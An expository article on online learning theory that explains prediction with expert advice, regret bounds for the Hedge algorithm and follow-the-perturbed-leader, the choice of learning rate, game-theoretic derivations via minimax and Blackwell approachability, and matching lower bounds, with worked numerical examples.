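# Hedging across a set of policies: worst-case guarantees for learning agents and where they hold

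## What does a worst-case guarantee promise a learning agent?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies agents that must learn while they act. One of its central problems is prediction with expert advice. An agent has a set of candidate policies and must act in every round without knowing which of them are good. It can spread its trust over the whole set and shift that trust towards the policies with better records. With some ways of shifting it, the agent provably ends up doing nearly as well as the best policy in the set. The proof assumes nothing about where outcomes come from. They may be random, follow a pattern, or be picked by an opponent who wants the agent to fail.

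The standard illustration is weather forecasting, as set up in *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997). Each morning you hear N forecasters give their probabilities of rain, then announce your own probability p. By evening it has either rained (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and each forecast is penalized by its distance from y. Your penalty, |p − y|, is the chance you would have been wrong if you had tossed a biased coin to predict rain with probability p.

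### The game and the score

In general form, each of T rounds runs like this:

1. Each of the N policies recommends an action.
2. The agent chooses a probability distribution over the policies, giving policy i the probability p(i), and draws one policy to follow.
3. The world, or an opponent, sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every policy, without seeing which one the agent drew.
4. The agent pays the loss of the policy it drew, and sees the losses of all the others too.

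The literature usually calls the policies "experts", though they need not be competent. In an example from *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022), one expert always gives a 10% chance, another always 20%, and so on. The term does not refer here to "mixture of experts", a neural-network architecture that routes each input to some of the network's internal parts.

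The agent's expected loss in a round is the average of the policies' losses, weighted by the probabilities. Adding this up over T rounds gives the agent's total. Its *regret* is that total minus the total of the best single policy:

regret = (agent's total expected loss) − (smallest total loss of any one policy)

If the best policy loses 300 over 1,000 rounds and the agent loses 340, the agent's regret is 40, or 0.04 per round. This comparison is made in hindsight, because nobody knows until the end which policy the agent should have followed.

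The usual target is *sublinear regret*, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. A regret of √T, for example, is 10 after a hundred rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The field's term for this, "no-regret", is a bit misleading because total regret can keep growing forever. Total regret can also be negative, when an agent happens to switch policies at the right moments and does better than it would have by following any single policy throughout.

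*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) fixes the number of rounds, takes the worst regret that any adversary can cause in that many rounds, and requires the average regret per round to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Because this definition takes the worst case before the limit, one bound covers every sequence of a given length. Under a weaker definition, the number of rounds before average regret becomes small could differ for each sequence, and an agent partway through a sequence would not know that number.

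A worst-case guarantee assumes that the agent can score the policies. Herrmann's counterexample is a novice who watches two mathematicians write down different answers to a problem she cannot solve. She cannot tell whether either answer is right, so she cannot use their track record to score them.

### Why the promise has to be relative

A worst-case guarantee promises the agent an average result almost as good as that of the best policy in its set. Singla (2022), in *Online Learning for Full and Partial Feedback*, explains why stronger promises fail, using an investor who guesses every morning whether a share will rise or fall. If one policy is right 70% of the time, she should be right almost 70% of the time, though perhaps on different days. She can't expect to be right every day, because none of the policies may have any useful information. She also can't expect to be right on every day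 when at least one policy is right. If enough policies guess at random, at least one will be right on almost every day, but she can't tell in advance which one.

If a fair coin decides each outcome, 0 or 1, any prediction rule is wrong with probability 1/2 in each round, so its expected number of mistakes over T rounds is T/2. This is an average over all 2^T equally likely sequences, so for every rule there is at least one sequence on which the expected number of mistakes is at least T/2. An agent that ignores all evidence and guesses by tossing its own coin makes T/2 mistakes in expectation on every sequence. No learning rule can therefore have a lower absolute worst-case loss than random guessing, which is why Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call such an analysis "fruitless".

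We can infer little about ordinary cases from this worst-case limit. For example, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), a program can correctly predict more than half the bits a person makes up, because people are bad at producing random ones.

A relative standard avoids the problem because the policies cannot predict the coin flips either. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that most sequences look like noise to the agent and all the policies, so the agent easily does about as well as the best policy. The difficult sequences have some structure that one policy exploits, and the agent has to find that policy quickly.

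The argument works only if the pool is not too large. If the pool has one policy for each of the 2^T possible sequences, one of them is always perfect, but the agent still expects T/2 mistakes against the coin, so its expected regret is T/2. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) makes the general point that without some assumption about either the data or the class of predictors in the comparison, the best anyone can do is predict equal probabilities forever. The worst-case approach moves the assumptions from the world, which the agent does not control, to the pool, which it may have chosen itself. The value of the guarantee then depends on how good the pool is. If the best policy in the pool is wrong 45% of the time, an agent that is wrong 46% of the time has kept to its bound.

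### Why the agent must hedge

If an agent uses a deterministic rule to pick the most promising policy from its pool each round, an opponent who knows the rule can make the agent's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose the pool contains two policies, "always say 0" and "always say 1". The opponent works out what the agent will say next and sets the outcome to the opposite, so the agent is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two policies is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to T, and the better one makes at most T/2. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/2. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result, after the information theorist Thomas Cover.

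With more policies, a deterministic agent can do worse relative to the best one. According to a theorem in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a deterministic agent with N policies can lose T over T rounds while the best policy loses at most T/N. Suppose that in each round, the policy the agent is about to follow has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. The N policies' total losses then add up to T, so at least one policy loses no more than T/N.

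An opponent who knows a deterministic rule can simulate it and write down the whole ruinous sequence before the first round, so the opponent does not need to watch the game.

Letting the agent abstain from doubtful rounds doesn't solve the problem either. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) lets a deterministic agent abstain for a loss of c per round, and the environment still forces a regret of at least cT/2. The environment makes the agent wrong whenever it commits, and whenever the agent abstains, it chooses the outcome that favors the better constant policy.

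Deterministic rules can still give a useful guarantee when the best forecaster is nearly perfect. For yes-or-no predictions, Slivkins analyses a deterministic weighted vote that makes at most slightly more than twice as many mistakes as the best forecaster, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of N. If the best forecaster is wrong 30% of the time, the bound allows the vote to be wrong about 60% of the time. The two constant policies show that no deterministic rule can improve on the factor of two.

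Randomizing limits the damage an opponent can do. Suppose the agent says 1 with probability 0.6 and the opponent knows that probability. The opponent's best reply is 0, which gives the agent an expected loss of 0.6, whereas a deterministic agent would have lost 1. The policy "always say 1" loses 1 to the same reply. The opponent can no longer hurt the agent without doing at least as much damage to a policy the agent trusts, and an agent that reduces its trust in the damaged policies can keep up with the best policy in the set.

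The guarantee holds only if the opponent doesn't know the result of the current draw, though it may know the agent's probabilities. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* describes such an adversary as "near-omniscient" and notes that if it could also foresee the draws, Cover's impossibility result would apply again. In *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022), the adversary sees the distribution the agent has committed to, and multiplicative reweighting still keeps regret to the order of √(T log N). An agent counts as deterministic here if an opponent can reproduce its random numbers.

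An agent that randomizes must also adjust its probabilities based on past results. If it always tosses a fair coin, it expects T/2 mistakes on a sequence of T 1s, while the policy "always say 1" makes none. The standard way to adjust the probabilities is the Hedge algorithm, which shrinks each policy's weight according to its losses.

Some agents can hedge without randomizing. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a game in which the agent guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary reveals another, and the agent's loss is the squared difference. Guessing the average of all past numbers is a deterministic rule, yet its regret against the best fixed guess is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the adversary chooses after seeing the guess. Cover's argument does not apply here because the agent can take a middle position. For example, a guess of 0.5 never has a loss above 0.25. An investor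 who can split her money between two shares can also take a middle position. An agent that must choose one whole action or another cannot, but a lottery over the actions serves the same purpose.

### Opponents that react

The theory distinguishes opponents by whether the agent's past actions influence them. An *oblivious adversary* chooses the entire sequence of losses in advance, possibly at random. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each round's losses at the start of that round and may take into account the agent's earlier actions. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines both adversaries this way. Neither adversary sees the agent's random choice for the current round before setting that round's losses.

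An adaptive adversary need not be hostile or even a person. Slivkins gives the example of a website that changes its layout, after which users slowly get used to the new design and come to dislike the old one. In another example, a seller offers a discount, and customers try the product, grow fond of it and later pay full price.

Regret bounds such as Hedge's also hold against adaptive adversaries, which can set losses based on the agent's earlier actions. Low regret means less in that setting, because the best policy is scored on losses that the agent's own actions helped produce. In an example from Slivkins, option 2 looks consistently better as long as the agent plays option 1, but option 1 might have looked better had the agent always played option 2. Policy regret instead compares the agent's result with what would have happened had it followed another policy from the start.

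### How it differs from a statistical guarantee

Most guarantees in machine learning are statistical. They assume that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a predictor fitted to past draws will probably do well on new ones.

Orabona derives regret from this starting point. In the number-guessing game, suppose the adversary draws its numbers independently from a distribution with variance σ². The best guess is the mean, which has an expected total loss of σ²T, so the natural score for a learner is the amount by which its total loss exceeds σ²T. Orabona then rewrites σ²T as the smallest expected total loss that any fixed guess could achieve, and drops the assumption about the distribution. The agent's regret is then its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed guess on the actual sequence.

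A worst-case guarantee can be worded almost identically to a statistical one, but its probabilities refer only to the agent's own random draws, so no shift in the data can invalidate it. The probabilities in a statistical guarantee refer to the data, and the theorem no longer applies if the distribution shifts.

The regret of a simple rule, always following the policy with the lowest average loss so far, depends heavily on how the losses are generated. If each policy's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule has regret of order √(T log(NT)), as Slivkins notes. But the rule is deterministic, so an adversary can make it lose in every round.

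A worst-case guarantee bounds total regret over a whole sequence, but it does not ensure that any policy will do well on the next case. A guarantee about the next case requires bringing back the statistical assumption. If the data are independent draws, a standard conversion turns a regret bound into an ordinary statistical guarantee.

### Origins

The idea began in game theory and statistics. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed measuring a decision against the best one available, and Orabona traces the name "regret" to John Milnor in the same year. In 1956 David Blackwell worked out which long-run averages a player can force, whatever the opponent does, in a repeated game with vector payoffs. James Hannan constructed the first strategy with vanishing average regret in 1957, and in the 1960s Cover settled what a predictor of binary sequences can achieve. Computer scientists took up the problem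 around 1990. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed the weighted majority vote, and Vladimir Vovk developed a closely related method. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire followed, and their 1997 paper gave Hedge its name.

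## How does reweighting produce a bound that no outcome sequence can break?

Hedge follows policies in proportion to their weights, so an opponent can only hurt the agent by making heavily weighted policies lose. Each such loss shrinks the total weight, which can't fall below the weight of the best policy. So if the agent has lost a lot, even the best policy must have lost nearly as much. The proof of this guarantee takes only a few lines, and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the result "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

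### The algorithm

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce the problem with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He wagers the same sum on every race and splits it among them according to how well each is doing. He hopes to end the season with nearly as much as if he had given all the money to the luckiest friend.

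Before the first round, the agent picks a positive number η, the learning rate, and gives each of its N policies a weight of 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. Add up the weights to get the total, W.
2. Follow policy i with probability p(i) = (weight of i) / W.
3. Observe every policy's loss, between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by exp(−η × loss).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a policy's weight is exp(−η × its total loss so far). The order of the losses doesn't affect the weight, and the agent only needs to store N totals. With η = 0.05, a policy that has lost 10 more than the leader has 61% of the leader's weight, and one that has lost 100 more has less than 1%.

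If η is close to zero, the agent hardly learns. As η grows without limit, Hedge turns into the rule of always following the policy with the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) notes this and gives a sequence on which the rule fails. One policy loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. From the second round on, the policy that leads at the start of each round loses 1 in that round, so the agent loses about T over T rounds, although each policy loses only about T/2.

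Hedge has low regret on this sequence because the two totals never differ by more than half a point. With a small η, that difference barely changes the weights, so the agent loses only slightly more than ½ per round. Over 10,000 rounds with η = 0.0235, its regret is about 30, compared with about 5,000 for following the leader.

Suppose the agent wants to put little probability on policies with large past losses but also stay close to an even spread. It could minimize the weighted average of the policies' total losses plus 1/η times the relative entropy, which measures how far its probabilities are from an even spread. The exact solution is Hedge's exponential form, which Seldin (2025) sets as an exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

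### A small example

Take three policies, A, B and C, and set η = ln 2, so that a loss of 1 halves a policy's weight.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities | Losses | Agent's expected loss | W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.250 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.714 | 1.125 |
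| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.444 | 0.875 |

The agent's expected losses add up to about 2.08. Policy A loses 1 in total, B loses 2 and C loses 3, so the agent's regret is about 1.08.

### The proof

H is the agent's total expected loss over T rounds, and L* is the total loss of the best policy. The proof gives the final value of W a lower bound that depends on L* and an upper bound that depends on H.

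The floor is immediate. W is a sum of positive weights, one of which belongs to the best policy, so

W ≥ exp(−η L*).

In the example, the final W is 0.875 and policy A's weight is 0.5.

For the ceiling, look at a single round. Each policy holds a share p(i) of the total weight, and the update multiplies that share by exp(−η × loss of i). Therefore

(W after) / (W before) = the sum over all policies of p(i) × exp(−η × loss of i).

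The right-hand side is the average of exp(−η × loss) for a policy drawn with Hedge's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma limits such averages. If a random quantity X always lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, then

average of exp(−ηX) ≤ exp(−ηm + η²/8).

The term η²/8 comes from a bound on the variance of X. As a function of η, the logarithm of the average has value 0 and slope −m at η = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of X under probabilities reweighted by the exponential factor. A quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the curve rises above the line −ηm by at most (1/2)(1/4)η² = η²/8.

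Here m is the agent's expected loss in the round, which we can call h. The lemma gives

W after ≤ W before × exp(−ηh + η²/8).

In round 1 of the example, W shrinks to 0.667 of its former value, and the lemma's limit is 0.669.

W starts at N. Multiplying the limits for all T rounds gives the ceiling:

W ≤ N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8).

In the example this is 0.905, just above the actual 0.875. Since the floor cannot exceed the ceiling,

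exp(−η L*) ≤ N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives the bound:

**H ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.**

For the example, the bound allows a regret of 1.58 + 0.35 = 1.93, and the actual regret was 1.08.

De Rooij and colleagues' version of the proof splits the regret into two parts by comparing the agent's loss with what they call the mix loss, which is the drop in ln W divided by η. The total mix loss exceeds L* by at most (ln N)/η, because the best policy starts with only 1/N of the weight. The agent's loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 per round, and equals it in any round where every policy loses the same amount.

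In the example, the regret of 1.08 consists of 0.78 from the starting weights and 0.30 from the gap between the agent's loss and the mix loss. The proof bounds these at 1.58 and 0.35. Most of the slack comes from the floor, which leaves out B and C even though they still hold three-sevenths of the weight.

Textbooks and papers state the bound with different constants. In his main text, Seldin replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for nonnegative x. This gives a term of ηT/2 instead of ηT/8, which makes the final bound twice as large. But the inequality works for nonnegative losses of any size and gives a bound that depends on their squares, which helps an agent that has to estimate losses it did not see. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) applies Hoeffding's lemma to losses with a range of length R, so each round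 adds ηR²/8 to the bound.

### Choosing the learning rate

A larger η reduces (ln N)/η, because the agent finds good policies faster, but it raises ηT/8, because the agent reacts more to noise. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

η = √(8 ln N / T).

Each term is then √(T ln N / 8), and together they give

**regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).**

For T = 10,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is about 107 with 10 policies, 186 with 1,000, and 263 with a million. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies, N, because it depends on the logarithm of N. With 10 policies, the average regret per round is at most about 0.011, and playing four times as many rounds would halve that limit. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller leading term when both N and T are large.

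The tuned Hedge changes its weights slowly. With 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so losing a full point reduces a policy's weight by only about 4%. Doubling or halving η makes the bound only 25% larger, so its exact value is not critical.

An agent with prior opinions can start with unequal weights that add up to 1. Freund and Schapire show that if policy i starts with weight w, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the comparison with policy i. If the agent gives half the starting weight to one of 1,000 policies and divides the rest evenly, the logarithm for that policy falls from 6.9 to 0.7, while the logarithm for each of the others rises only from 6.9 to 7.6. Acting on a strong hunch therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly if the hunch is wrong.

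The argument also covers groups of policies. If 100 of 1,000 equally weighted policies do well, their combined weight can set the floor. The agent then does nearly as well as the worst member of the group, and the logarithm in the bound is ln 10 instead of ln 1,000.

The regret bound applies to the agent's expected loss, but its actual loss depends on which policies it draws. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) lists Hedge's bound alongside the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a running total is likely to stray from its expectation when each step's deviation is bounded and averages zero whatever came before. Over 10,000 rounds, this inequality keeps the actual loss within about 272 of the expected loss with a probability of at least 95%. An unlucky series of draws could therefore add more to the agent's loss than the 107 in the regret bound, although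 the Azuma–Hoeffding limit also grows only in proportion to √T. The gambler avoids this risk because he splits his stake and gets the weighted average.

### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best η depends on T, which the agent may not know in advance. In that case, the agent can use the doubling trick. It runs Hedge for 1 round, then restarts it for 2 rounds, then 4, 8 and so on, each time with the η that suits the new period's length. The bounds for the separate periods form a geometric series, so the last few periods make up most of the total. Seldin shows that the regret after any number of rounds T is at most about 3.4 times √(T ln N / 2). For 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 366, compared with 107 when the agent knows T in advance.

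It is better to lower η gradually and keep the totals than to restart, which discards everything the agent has learned. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) quotes a bound for any decreasing sequence of learning rates: regret is at most (ln N)/η(T) plus one-eighth of the sum of all the η(t). With η(t) = 2√(ln N / t), each part is at most ½√(T ln N), so the regret is at most √(T ln N) at every T. For the same 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152.

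The agent has to recompute all the weights from the total losses whenever η changes. If it only multiplied the old weights by the new factor, early losses would count more heavily than recent ones.

Lowering η gradually also helps when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the best policy's average loss is lower than every other policy's by at least Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that with at least three policies, the decreasing version's expected regret against the best policy is then at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ, however long the game lasts. For 10 policies and Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 342.

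Hedge with a constant η tuned to T still has regret of order √(T ln N) on such data, and so does the version with restarts. A constant η suited to a long game is very small, so the agent is slow to concentrate on the best policy even when the evidence is clear. The decreasing version starts with a large η and concentrates much sooner. The standard worst-case analysis gives all three versions bounds of the same order, so it does not show this difference.

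De Rooij and colleagues set the learning rate from the data. The term ηT/8 is only a worst-case estimate of the gap between the agent's loss and the mix loss, and the agent can measure the real gap as it goes. Their algorithm, AdaHedge, sets η to ln N divided by the gap accumulated so far. If the policies rarely disagree, or one policy soon holds nearly all the weight, the accumulated gap grows slowly and η stays high.

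### When the best policy loses little

The bound √(T ln N / 2) grows with every round, even one in which no policy loses anything. Freund and Schapire's original proof avoids this by using a different upper bound on W.

Let β = exp(−η), so that a policy's weight shrinks by a factor of β for each unit of loss. The curve β^x bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is 1 − (1 − β)x. Averaging over the policies, and using the fact that 1 − z ≤ exp(−z), gives

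W after ≤ W before × exp(−(1 − β)h).

There is no separate charge per round here, so rounds in which the agent loses nothing are free. Combining this ceiling with the same floor as before gives

H ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

Suppose the agent knows in advance that the best policy will lose at most K. With β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln N / K)), its regret is at most

√(2K ln N) + ln N.

If the best of 10 policies loses no more than 100 over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 24, compared with 107 from the general formula. If it is known in advance that some policy will lose nothing, setting β close to zero keeps the agent's total loss close to ln N, or about 2.3, in a game of any length. The advantage shrinks as the best policy's loss grows, and once that loss reaches about a quarter of a point per round, the general bound is tighter.

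An agent rarely knows K. In *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) adjust η during the game so that the agent doesn't need to know it. The resulting regret is of order √(L*(1 − L*/T) ln N), which is small if the best policy loses almost never or almost always. But the constants matter, because the bound, as de Rooij and colleagues restate it, has a leading factor of 4 and an additional 39 ln N.

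With 10 policies, 10,000 rounds and a best policy whose total loss is 100, this bound is about 150, which is worse than the general bound of 107. If there are 1,000,000 rounds and the best policy loses 10,000, it is about 694, which is better than the general bound of 1,073. AdaHedge's bound has half the leading factor.

### Following a perturbed leader

Hannan's 1957 strategy fixes following the leader by adding random noise. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a simpler proof and a better bound in 2003, partly by changing the distribution of the noise. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) extended the method to learning rates that change during the game.

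For each policy, the agent draws a random bonus from the exponential distribution with mean 1. It divides the bonus by η, subtracts the result from the policy's total loss, and follows the policy with the smallest adjusted total. On the alternating sequence that defeats the plain rule, the leader is always just half a point ahead. When η is small, the scaled bonuses are typically much larger than that lead, since their average size is 1/η, so an opponent who knows both totals still can't tell which policy the agent will follow.

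The proof uses a hypothetical second agent that has the same bonuses but sees each round's losses before choosing. It follows the policy that will lead once the round is over. Induction on the number of rounds shows that, without bonuses, this agent would never do worse than the best policy over the whole game. With bonuses, its total loss can exceed the best policy's by at most 1/η times the difference between the largest bonus and the best policy's bonus. The largest of N bonuses averages at most 1 + ln N and the best policy's averages 1, so the expected excess is at most (ln N)/η.

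The real agent can't see the losses in advance, but it usually makes the same choice anyway. The two choices can differ only if the current round changes the leader, and a round can't do that if the leader is more than 1 ahead. The exponential distribution makes this easy to check: however large a bonus the leader needed to get in front, the chance that its lead is less than 1 is at most 1 − exp(−η), which is below η. The real agent therefore loses at most η more per round than the imaginary one, and

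regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

The best choice of η gives a bound of 2√(T ln N), or about 303 for 10 policies and 10,000 rounds. That is nearly three times Hedge's sharpest bound, though both grow at the same rate. Hutter and Poland like the method because its proof remains simple when η changes, and because it also applies to decision problems other than choosing from a list of policies.

The agent can use one set of bonuses for the whole game if the opponent never sees its choices. Otherwise, past choices would gradually reveal the bonuses, so the agent has to draw new ones every round.

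### What the proof used

Hedge's proof needs no assumption about how outcomes arise, because each inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1. It does rely on five conditions:

1. **The losses lie in a known range.** Hoeffding's lemma needs the range, and so does the choice of η.
2. **The agent sees every policy's loss in every round.** Without all the losses, it can't update all the weights. An agent that sees only the loss of its own action has to estimate the others, and its regret bound is larger.
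3. **Losses add up.** A policy's weight is the exponential of a sum, and the proof compares two sums. A disaster in one round counts for at most 1, whatever it might do to the agent's later prospects.
4. **The current coin flip is hidden.** Otherwise the agent's expected loss in a round need not equal the weighted average of the policies' losses.
5. **The comparison uses the outcomes that occurred.** L* is the best policy's total on the sequence the agent actually faced, even if the world would have responded differently to that policy.

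## Why can such a bound exist, and how small can it be?

Game theory gives a reason, missing from Hedge's proof, why an agent can keep up with the best of its policies against a hostile opponent. It also provides a second way to derive the same bound. A lower bound based on coin flips then shows that no algorithm can have a much smaller one.

### Letting the opponent commit first

The T rounds can be treated as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to minimize its regret and an opponent picks the losses to maximize it. Since the game has a last round, both sides can in principle find their best play by working backwards from it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do this for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. When forecasting rain, for example, their optimal agent announces the probability at which a wet day and a dry day would leave it equally badly off. With three forecasters and four days, optimal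 play on both sides gives a regret of 17/16. But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of forecasters, and this method does not give a general formula.

Changing the order of moves makes the game easier to analyze. In the original game, the agent commits to its probabilities and the opponent then chooses the losses. Suppose instead that the opponent must first announce the distribution from which it will draw the round's losses. The agent's best reply is then to follow the policy with the smallest expected loss.

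Moving second can never hurt the agent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that it doesn't help either, provided that:

- both sides can randomize, and neither sees the other's draw before moving;
- the expected payment is linear in each side's probabilities;
- each side has finitely many options (the theorem also has versions for some infinite sets).

The agent has N options, one for each policy. The opponent could set any losses between 0 and 1, but *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) shows that the worst case needs only 0s and 1s, which leaves the opponent 2^N options. In each round, the players compete over the agent's expected loss plus the value of the rest of the game. This sum is linear in each player's probabilities, so the exchange works in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the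 start.

The bound fails if the agent can't randomize. In a bit-guessing game, hearing the opponent's distribution first would then reduce the agent's loss by at least ½ per round, which accounts for the regret of T/2 over T rounds in Cover's argument.

Once the opponent has to move first, the regret is easy to bound. In every round the agent's expected loss is no larger than that of any policy i, because the agent picked the smallest. Policy i can only finish ahead of the agent by being lucky, in the sense of losing less than the announced distributions predicted. Let G(i) be policy i's total luck, meaning the sum over all rounds of its expected loss minus its actual loss. Each term averages zero given the past and has a range of 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives

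average of exp(η G(i)) ≤ exp(η²T/8)

for any positive η. The exponential of the largest G(i) is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so its average is at most N exp(η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η,

expected regret ≤ expected largest G(i) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best η gives √(T ln N / 2), which is exactly Hedge's bound. The agent in this argument has no learning rate, since η appears only in the proof. The argument proves that a good strategy exists for the original game but does not construct one.

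### Steering the vector of regrets

Blackwell's approachability theorem does produce a strategy. In the repeated games it covers, the player's payoff in each round is a vector (a list of numbers), and the player wants the average payoff to come arbitrarily close to a target set, whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex target in a game with finitely many moves, Blackwell proved that the player can do this exactly when, for every distribution over moves the opponent might announce, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the target set. So if the player could hit the target in every round by moving second, it can approach the target in the long run while moving first.

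For hedging, let the i-th entry of the vector be the agent's loss minus policy i's loss. The running total then lists the agent's regret against every policy. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. The agent has a good reply to any announced distribution of losses, because following the policy with the smallest expected loss leaves no entry positive in expectation.

Blackwell's strategy finds the point of the target nearest to the current average and plays so that the next expected payoff does not fall on the wrong side of the boundary at that point. When the payoffs are regrets, this strategy is known in game theory as regret matching. The agent follows each policy with a probability proportional to its positive regret against that policy, and ignores policies whose regret is zero or negative. If no regret is positive, the agent can follow any policy.

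The proof tracks D, the sum of the squares of the positive regrets. Write R(i) for the regret against policy i if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the agent's expected loss in a round is h, the round adds h − loss(i) to the regret against policy i, and so

D after ≤ D before + 2 × (sum of R(i) × (h − loss(i))) + (sum of (h − loss(i))²).

The middle term is zero for any losses, because the agent's probabilities are proportional to R(i) and the policies' average loss under those probabilities is h. The last term is at most N, so D is at most NT after T rounds, and no regret exceeds √(NT). The average regret per round is therefore at most √(N/T), which goes to zero as T grows.

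This guarantee is weaker than Hedge's. Over 10,000 rounds, regret matching guarantees a regret of at most 316 with 10 policies and 3,162 with 1,000, compared with 107 and 186 for Hedge. But the agent doesn't need to set a learning rate or know the number of rounds. On the four rounds used earlier to illustrate Hedge with policies A, B and C, regret matching starting from an even spread has a regret of about 1.17, compared with 1.08 for Hedge.

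### From Hedge back to the minimax theorem

Hedge's own proof never uses the minimax theorem, so we can also run the argument in reverse and derive the theorem from Hedge.

Consider a game in which Row picks one of N rows, Column picks one of M columns, and Row pays Column the amount in the chosen cell, between 0 and 1. Let U be the expected payment under best play if Row must announce her probabilities first, and V the expected payment if Column must announce his first. Announcing first is never an advantage, so V ≤ U. U and V are in fact equal, by the minimax theorem.

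1. Let both players run Hedge for T rounds. Row treats the rows as her policies, and a row's loss is its expected payment against Column's current probabilities. Column treats the columns as his policies, and a column's loss is 1 minus its expected payment. Let c be the average expected payment per round.
2. By Hedge's bound, c exceeds the average payment of the best single row by at most √(ln N / 2T). A row's average payment over the game equals its payment against Column's average probabilities. If Column announced those averages in advance, Row's best reply would cost her at most V, because V is the most that Column can secure by announcing first. Therefore c ≤ V + √(ln N / 2T).
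3. The same reasoning for Column gives c ≥ U − √(ln M / 2T).
4. Combining the two, U − V ≤ √(ln N / 2T) + √(ln M / 2T). U and V do not depend on T, and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, so U = V.

The proof also gives a way to solve the game, because the players' average probabilities are nearly optimal strategies. With 10 rows and 10 columns, 10,000 rounds bring U and V to within 0.021 of each other.

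### Why no algorithm can do much better

Suppose a separate fair coin flip sets each policy's loss in each round to 0 or 1. Every agent and every policy then has an expected total loss of T/2 over T rounds, but regret compares the agent with whichever policy happened to lose least.

A policy's total loss has a standard deviation of √T/2. For large T, the N totals behave like independent normal variables, so the lowest total is expected to fall below T/2 by √T/2 times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.

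That maximum grows like √(2 ln N). To see that it gets this large, take a slightly lower threshold, b = √(2(1 − ε) ln N), for some small ε. Once b is at least 1, a standard normal variable exceeds it with probability at least exp(−b²/2)/(2b√(2π)). Multiplying by N, the expected number of variables above b is at least N^ε/(2b√(2π)). This grows without limit as N increases, so the chance that none of the N independent variables exceeds b goes to zero. The luckiest policy's advantage is therefore about

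(√T/2) × √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2).

This is the agent's average regret over all the coin sequences, so its regret on at least one sequence must be at least this large. Hedge's upper bound is the same expression, with the same constant. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the two bounds match for the forecasting game in the limit of large T and N.

Hedge's bound leaves some room for improvement when the pool is smaller. The expected maximum of 10 standard normal variables is 1.54, so with 10 policies the coins force a regret of about 77 over 10,000 rounds, whereas Hedge's bound is 107. The forced regret and the bound are 162 and 186 with 1,000 policies, and 243 and 263 with a million.

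The opponent can raise the regret it forces from 77 to 81 by making a random five of the ten policies lose in each round, which spreads the policies' totals out more. Hedge's guarantee for 10 policies is therefore at most about a third larger than the best possible one.

With two policies, separate coins for their losses force a regret of 0.28√T. If a single coin decides which of the two loses, the regret rises to √(T/2π), or about 0.40√T, which is the exact optimum for large T. Cover found this optimum in the 1960s for the policies "always say 0" and "always say 1". Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an agent that achieves it. The agent treats the remaining outcomes as fair coin flips, calculates the better policy's expected loss, and sets its prediction accordingly. Its regret is the same on every sequence.

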